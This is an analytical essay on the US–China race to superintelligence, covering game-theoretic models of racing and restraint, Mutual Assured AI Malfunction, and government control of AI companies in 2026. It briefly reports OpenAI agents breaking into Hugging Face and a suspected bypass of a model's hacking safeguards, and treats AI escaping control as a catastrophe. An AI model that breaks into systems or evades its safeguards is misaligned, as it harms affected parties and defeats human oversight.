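In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country made immensely rich by AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or make it give up its weapons. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear-armed country can destroy them without defeating the army first. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet Washington cannot safely invade it or make Kim Jong Un disarm. Fearon compares war between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side wins. He compares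 a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

For AI to change this, it would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts both:

- **A disarming strike.** The attacker must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.
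- **A perfect defence.** Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb doesn't need a missile. A state could smuggle one in or send it by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

Fearon claims only that AI won't let one nuclear power conquer another. He thinks it might help China to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and he worries most that it will help small groups to make biological and chemical weapons.

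The best reply is that a rival might not have time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, running 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The leader might then acquire several new weapons together, such as sensors that reveal submarines, a way to track mobile launchers, and effective missile defences. Most of Fearon's countermeasures are available in principle, but a rival needs warning and several years to build them, and it might get neither.

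Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that humans wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. But if nobody can tell what superintelligence could do, this argument gives no grounds for confidence that it would disarm China.

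The argument about time is stronger, but the leader also faces delays. It has to build and install the sensors and interceptors, and then trust them to protect its own cities, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several. A president would need to be nearly certain that the systems would work, which isn't possible if they are untested. Fearon therefore has the better case unless AI speeds up factories and military organisations about as much as it speeds up research.

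To be decisive, a lead also has to be large and lasting. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the need for a large lead with numbered levels of AI progress, where level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. A rival can narrow the lead by stealing the leader's model. The paper rates AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, on which only a five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. If theft fails, the rival can try sabotage.

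### A game with two thresholds

How much does all this matter for restraint? A small game gives an idea. Two identical states each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Winning alone is worth 10 points and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 6 each. An even race is worth 5 each. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, costs both states 100 points no matter who caused it. Its probability is zero if neither races, q if one does and p if both do. One state's expected score is then:

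| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −100q |
| **Race** | 10 − 100q | 5 − 100p |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 10 − 100q is more than 6, which means q is below 4 percent. If the rival races, joining in is the better choice when 5 − 100p is more than −100q, which means p − q is below 5 percentage points. Only the *extra* danger from a second racer matters in that case, because the rival has already created the rest.

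Four pairs of probabilities show what can happen:

| q | p | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 8 | 6 | 2 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8% | 10% | 2 | 6 | −5 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 2% | 10% | 8 | 6 | −5 | −2 | Chicken |
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 6 | −15 | −10 | Holding back is always better |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 6. In an assurance game, each state prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other won't. Nobody has changed the prizes between the first two rows. The states have only come to think that racing is more dangerous. (In chicken, each state wants to be the only racer but would rather give way than race together.)

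An assurance game can still end in a race if the states don't trust each other to hold back. Suppose q is 8 percent and p is 10 percent, and let r be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if 6r − 8(1 − r) is more than 2r − 5(1 − r), which means r must be above 3/7, or about 43 percent. A state that thinks its rival has an even chance of holding back should therefore hold back too.

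That changes if losing would mean domination. If losing is worth −100, as bad as the catastrophe, and the other values stay the same, a state should still hold back when it expects its rival to, but it now has to be 96 percent sure. If Fearon is right, winning and losing are closer in value. With winning worth 7 and losing worth 4, both thresholds drop to 1 percent, and even a small risk of catastrophe is enough to make restraint attractive. An agreement is therefore still possible when both sides believe a lead would be decisive, but each will demand far more proof that the other is complying.

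The game also implies that safety research can make a race more likely. If better safety methods cut q from 8 percent to 3 percent and p from 10 percent to 4 percent, the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had trusted each other enough to get 6 each might now race and get 1 each.

These numbers are illustrative, and the game is simplified. Real governments choose repeatedly, can adjust their speed, and learn something about what the other is doing. They may also disagree about the risks. If one puts q at 1 percent and the other at 10, only one of them needs persuading. The game treats each country as a single player, although companies do most of the building and have competitors at home. It also assumes both states start level, and it leaves out sabotage and war.

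### What the published models assume

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be very dangerous even for the likely winner. Like those who favor a race, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care above all about survival. A rival that foresees its own defeat would then have a reason to attack. Developing the AI in a hurry would also make its makers more likely to lose control of it, which would be a disaster if it were strong enough to beat every army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would threaten democracy at home.

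Their example gives mutual restraint 10 points, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. This is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. A state with those payoffs needs only an 11 percent chance that its rival will cooperate to make restraint worthwhile. That threshold is low almost entirely because racing alone scores only 2, and someone who expects to win safely will not accept that score.

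Katzke and Futerman also describe how a cautious government could conclude that it should race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington thinks Chinese domination would be at least as bad as losing control, it will choose to build. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

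The risk of war is the most doubtful part of the case against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* describes three ways in which a country could race without provoking an attack, but considers none of them safe to rely on: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can still win. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, are less sure that an attack would follow. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that strikes might not end a rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. If leaders do dismiss superintelligence, they may be less likely to attack, but they will also neglect the risk of losing control of it.

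*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 points for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. It lowers the mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races, so a state loses nothing by racing. The paper relies more on the argument that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

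Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the two states are level. Each either pauses or races. A racer gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, on how much the winner gains over the loser, on how uncertain the technology is, and on the cost of catastrophe measured against the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

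| Assumptions | Both race if catastrophe costs less than | Both pause regardless if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 safe wins | 8.9 safe wins |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The race is an assurance game between the two thresholds. Uncertainty helps because a state that can't be sure of winning by cutting corners has less reason to cut them.

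Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only real chance of winning. In late 2026, that would make China the more likely of the two to race. But China's plans and spending don't look like such a sprint, which suggests that Beijing sees the prize differently or lacks the chips to try.

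The 15 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Roussel and colleagues derive it partly from a survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The survey measured general worry, not the effect of a race. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's order on AI safety the same year. Trump has since cancelled that order. Public opinion has been steadier. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe. The institute campaigns for a moratorium, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it. Another author is Leonard Dung, so the paper is not independent of *Against racing to AGI* or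 of the one he wrote with Rendall.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the same risks. He argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China waiting quietly while America pulls ahead, and on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. Aschenbrenner is right that a close race leaves no time for caution, but a leader who pauses gives up the lead that made pausing possible. His plan therefore works only if the leader pauses in time and the follower doesn't overtake it.

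### Whether a faster race is safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption, shared by most of these authors, that speed is dangerous. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, and so assume the worst. Her evidence is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, reaching AGI quickly would shorten this period. AGI could then help leaders simulate a crisis and see how the other side might react to a blockade or sanctions.

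Miles Brundage, who once advised OpenAI on policy, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the problem. Competitors cut corners, and outside experts who used to have months to test some new models had days or weeks by 2025. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in. He expects a fast race to tempt governments to strike first, because a rival's position could change within weeks.

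Kreps's case depends on openness. She assumes that governments can observe roughly how large and capable each other's systems are, and she admits that a state which discloses more than its rival may suffer for it. A race gives both sides reasons to hide that information. Nuclear history doesn't support the case for speed either. Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955, but the worst crisis, over Cuba, came seven years later. Satellite photographs dispelled the belief in a missile gap. Openness, which Brundage also wants, could reduce the danger at any pace of development. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas many experts now expect it within ten.

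### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that neither a race nor a voluntary pause will hold, and propose deterrence in their place. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI.) Under mutual assured destruction, the nuclear arrangement that inspired their idea, no state attacks because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction or MAIM, works like this:

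1. A state begins a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. Its rivals find out, through spying or by watching its data centres.
3. They feel threatened whatever happens. If the project succeeds, its owner may dominate them. If the owner loses control, everyone suffers.
4. They sabotage it, first by secretly spoiling the training of the model, then with open cyberattacks, and in the last resort by bombing data centres.
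5. Since every state expects this, none makes an all-out attempt.

The authors believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens in those centres.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires states to attack something that a rival is still building. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and his co-authors mention. It held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

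One difficulty with attacking a rival's AI projects is detecting them. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI also improves through better algorithms and hardware, which nobody can stop by disabling a few large data centres. As training becomes more efficient and spreads over many sites, it will be harder to monitor and attack. A government might also bomb a building because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there.

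It is also unclear when a state should act. A nuclear test is a single event that everyone can recognise, whereas AI improves from one model to the next, and companies train those models to sell them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. Beijing may act too late if it waits for proof that an American model can improve itself without help, but acting sooner would mean attacking an ordinary business.

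The gravest worry about deterrence is escalation. Covert sabotage becomes harder as companies and governments improve their computer security, perhaps with the help of AI. *Against racing to AGI* warns that missiles might then be the only deterrent left. The paper still doesn't reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and a delay would give researchers time to work on safety.

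The game above can show when the threat of sabotage is believable. Suppose, ignoring accidents, that sabotage works four times in five and returns both states to an even race, worth 5 points each. The saboteur then expects 4 points, against 0 for doing nothing. If a war takes away 100 points, sabotage is worth trying only when the chance that it starts one is below 4 percent. But if losing the race means domination, at −100, the saboteur will accept up to an 84 percent chance of war. MAIM therefore deters best when both sides think a lead would be decisive, which is also when they will take the greatest risks to prevent one.

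Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that whether China attacks depends more on what its leaders believe than on what AI can actually do. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm China, but Chinese leaders may still attack if they think an American company is about to build one that can. They have no reason to attack if they think such an AI is impossible, or if they expect to copy the American breakthrough and use it better. Mueller doesn't think war is likely, since leaders rarely take large risks knowingly and deterrence between great powers usually works. Small, deniable attacks are harder to prevent, because a state that expects to hide its role has little fear of punishment.

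Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict: a well-defended data centre is harder to sabotage, but MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and private owners are unlikely to leave theirs exposed to reassure China. His least demanding advice is that a country in the lead should avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington could manage even this, because it has little influence compared with the companies and individuals who talk up AGI to attract investment.

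## State bomb programmes and competing AI companies

The pessimists' third premise is that companies build AI, so a government cannot promise restraint on their behalf. Companies also built and ran most of the plants that made the American bomb, but they worked to government orders and owned nothing they made.

| | Manhattan Project | American frontier AI | Chinese frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
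| Who decided to build | The president | Founders and investors | Founders and investors, with state encouragement |
| Who paid | The federal government | Investors, lenders and customers | Investors, banks and customers, with some state money |
| Who owned the result | The federal government | The companies | The companies, though many publish their weights |
| Who knew how it worked | A few officials, officers and scientists | Company staff | Company staff, and outsiders where weights are open |

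### How governments ran the bomb programmes

Roosevelt decided to build the bomb, and Congress funded it mostly without knowing what the money was for. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. A few congressional leaders learned its purpose in 1944, when the War Department needed more money. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, agreed in 1943 not to look into the project's plants. He got his first full briefing on the bomb thirteen days after he became president.

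General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge in September 1942. The army had never run chemical works on such a scale, so it relied on organisations with the right experience:

- **DuPont**, a chemical company, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State that made plutonium.
- **Union Carbide**, another chemical company, ran a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee that enriched uranium by forcing it through fine barriers as a gas.
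- **Tennessee Eastman**, part of the camera company Kodak, ran a second Oak Ridge plant, which separated uranium with magnets.
- **The University of California** managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

DuPont took the job reluctantly. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had made it notorious as a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War. It worked at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave up any patents, and had the government accept liability for accidents. Its engineers still shaped the first big reactor, insisting on 2,004 fuel tubes where the physicists had asked for about 1,500. When xenon, a waste product, began to stop the chain reaction in September 1944, the extra fuel kept it going.

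Groves let people know only what they needed for their own jobs. Most workers at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima. The scientists who did know had little influence over how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to drop it on Japan without first announcing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition went through army channels and never reached Truman.

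Congress made state control permanent with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. Nobody could patent a weapon. Information about making bombs or fissile material was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had thought of it, until the commission released it. Anyone who passed it to a foreign power could face the death penalty. The secrecy rules also shut out Britain, America's wartime partner. Companies could not own reactors until 1954, or the fuel in them until 1964.

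Companies therefore took part in the nuclear race but could not sell the bomb, publish how it worked or decide how fast to build it. They had more influence over aircraft and missiles, which firms such as Boeing and Lockheed built for profit, and in January 1961 President Eisenhower warned of the power of the "military-industrial complex". But the US government was these firms' only important customer for such weapons. Before the 1963 treaty could take effect, Kennedy had to win over generals and senators, against opposition from weapons scientists such as Edward Teller, but he did not have to persuade any company to stop testing, because none owned a bomb.

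The Soviet programme involved no private companies. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science, prisoners built many of the plants, and the bomb's designers worked in a closed town omitted from Soviet maps.

### What private control does to diplomacy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to build, and the US government is a small customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together report revenue of roughly $100 billion a year. Unlike DuPont at Hanford, they could lose the government's business and keep nearly all their customers. They earn their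 money by releasing models to the public. Each company decides when a model is safe enough to release, under a policy that it wrote and can change.

This makes diplomacy harder in three ways. First, a government must bind its companies before it can make a promise about them. Governments have done this before under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, opens private chemical plants to inspectors and obliges each member to make its rules binding on people and companies at home. The United States signed it in January 1993, ratified it in April 1997 and passed the law that applied it to American companies in October 1998. The process took almost six years even though the chemical industry supported the treaty.

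The companies also hold much of the knowledge that negotiators need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main civilian body for testing models, has a budget of only $10 million, which Ferguson compares unfavourably with the pay of one senior researcher at a top lab. Trump said of frontier models, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But the court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. A negotiator who wanted to limit military AI would have to ask the company how the model behaves and ask the Pentagon how it uses the model.

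The third difficulty is that a company gains from speed while other people bear part of the risk. Suppose releasing a model a month early earns its developer $2 billion but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost to everyone is $10 billion, so the developer should wait unless an extra month with the model is worth at least $8 billion to its users. However, a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has an expected gain of $1 billion from releasing early. The public also bore the risk of an accident at Hanford, but the government chose how much risk to take.

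Some evidence suggests that companies hurry. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives pushed for faster testing and that the company ignored staff worries about security, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

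Still, companies have reasons to be cautious, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Some also want rules, provided their competitors have to follow them too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most outspoken of several AI leaders calling for slower development of frontier models. Companies that want such rules may help a government reach an agreement, because a binding limit on everyone would let them slow down without falling behind their competitors.

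### What hold Beijing has over its companies

DeepSeek, Alibaba and most of their Chinese competitors are private too, but the Communist Party has more ways to control them. Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three party members. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of the three seats on its board. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the biggest technology firms to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to travel to the United States.

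Beijing can move very fast when it wants to. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments company founded by Alibaba's Jack Ma, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In August 2021 regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week and gave the industry two days to comply. The party-state could almost certainly order its main AI developers to stop doing something well before the US Congress could pass a law against it.

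But China's existing AI rules are narrower than this suggests. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that develop a model and use it only internally. Beijing would need new rules to limit training, and might again hold back for its developers' sake. Regulators can make a company withdraw a chatbot, but once the company has published a model's weights, they can't recall the copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

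Speed also does little to make a promise believable. The Soviet Union completely controlled its laboratories when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Washington would likewise doubt a Chinese order that no independent court or newspaper could examine. An American law takes longer to pass, but Beijing could read its text and watch the lawsuits over it. China can probably commit its companies faster, but it would still have to show that it had done so.

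### What Washington did in 2026

The US government has more power over its AI companies than pessimists assume, and in 2026 it used that power in two quite different ways.

The first was a dispute over military contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

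On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the armed forces. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

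After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A day later, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which sent the case to two courts, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* describes. They disagreed:

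- **California, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the ban on contractors had no basis in law, and that the government no longer claimed Anthropic had a "backdoor" into its deployed models.
- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute. It held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One judge dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

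The Pentagon didn't wait for the outcome. By June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reports.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that armed forces cannot depend on a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. But it is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a saboteur, because its restrictions were only contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

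Competition between developers helped the government in this dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and one of them quickly took the work. A country with several frontier developers has to bind more companies, but it can replace each of them more easily. The government also pushed for less restraint, since it wanted to remove the limits that Anthropic wanted on military AI. A government that owned its AI laboratories would not necessarily be more cautious with them, as Szilard and his colleagues found in 1945.

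The second use of government power concerned the release of new models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a process with these main steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic spying and for protecting military networks, uses secret tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
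2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose together which partners get it early.

The order makes the process voluntary and says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump postponed that version in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Politico reported that his former AI adviser David Sacks had opposed the draft.

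Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials apparently feared that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. The letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic complied under protest, arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

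The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. On the same day, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

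On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It waited until July for permission to release the model widely. Critics on both the left and right concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same point in June, and the progressive Center for American Progress reached that conclusion in August.

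These events refute the simplest version of the pessimists' premise, because they show that a president can, in a single evening, stop a private company from selling a frontier model. But the June letter only controlled who could use two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training its next model, or forbid the company's American employees to use the finished ones in their research. Washington has therefore already used the powers that an international limit on releasing dangerous models would need, but a limit on training would need something new.

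The system's secrecy is also a problem for diplomacy. The White House finished its review framework in August, after a meeting with the leading companies, but had not published it by the autumn. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers complained they couldn't see the rules. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Until the White House answers, nobody abroad can tell whether an American developer could legally submit a model to an international test.

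At the end of September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to stop the models from hacking, and to accept independent audits. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Lawyers' advice may make such promises rarer. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises corporate clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, because Congress and state prosecutors are likely to ask about those commitments.

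### What the law allows

The legal basis for all this is weak. Just Security argues that no president could impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Congress has authorised export controls, but it did so to keep goods and technology from foreigners, not to decide whether a product is safe for Americans.

Free speech law sets another limit. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They argue that classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts almost never permit. Banning companies from publishing weights or offering access to a model would raise a similar problem. The 1946 Act imposed such restrictions on nuclear physics, but the courts have never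 settled whether they were constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary ban, then dropped the case when another publication printed similar information.

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers while Congress has argued. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe what they require:

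| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

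New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, a trivial sum for a company with the $500 million in annual revenue that brings it under the law. None of the three laws requires a licence to train or release a model, and no state can sign a treaty. The laws do give outsiders information that a negotiator could use, and the audits in Illinois would be a step towards checking what companies say about themselves.

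The White House wants to stop states from doing even this. In its legislative framework of March 2026, which Ferguson quotes, it argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because such development has "key foreign policy and national security implications". It also asks Congress not to create a new federal regulator. A single national rule would make it easier for Washington to speak for the whole industry abroad, but removing the state laws without replacing them would leave it with less to offer other governments.

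Anthropic has proposed one replacement, a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence to check models, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

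After the June shutdown, a developer would understandably want a judge involved. But "imminent" is a demanding test for an international agreement. Under the 1963 treaty, Washington and Moscow gave up even small atmospheric tests that endangered nobody in particular. If Washington agreed with Beijing to forbid some kind of training run, it would need the power to stop American companies whether or not a given run was about to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic's bill would not give it that power.

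Congress seems unlikely to provide it soon. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the proposals of the House AI task force as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. WilmerHale expects the Congress that convenes in January 2027, after large Democratic gains, to investigate AI companies more closely. Hearings would at least help the government learn some of what the companies know and it doesn't.

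### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people think the simplest answer is for the state to build frontier AI itself. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of AI development by the end of the decade, and wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He expected the companies to keep working under government direction, much as Boeing and Lockheed work for the Pentagon.

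The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known official proposal for an AI "Manhattan Project" in November 2024. It recommended that Congress let the government sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for scarce materials. Groves had secured a similar rating in his first week in charge of the original project. The commission did not call for state ownership. Its proposal would have changed who paid for the race, but it would not have given anyone a reason to slow down.

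Congress set up no such programme. In January 2025 Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, but the money was to be private. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission gives scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories AI tools and data for research. It uses AI companies' models but leaves the companies in charge of building them.

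A state project would struggle to match what the companies already spend. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American national income, a share that would be roughly $130 billion today. The five biggest-spending American companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than six times as much, though not all of it is for AI. To get ahead of the companies, the government would have to take them over.

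Taking over AI companies would be much harder for the US government than taking control of nuclear technology was in 1946, when Congress only had to keep what the government already owned. AI companies belong to shareholders, and the Constitution requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. The government would also need a law. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. Nor could the government make the technology secret, since hundreds of millions of people use the models and anyone can download the Chinese ones.

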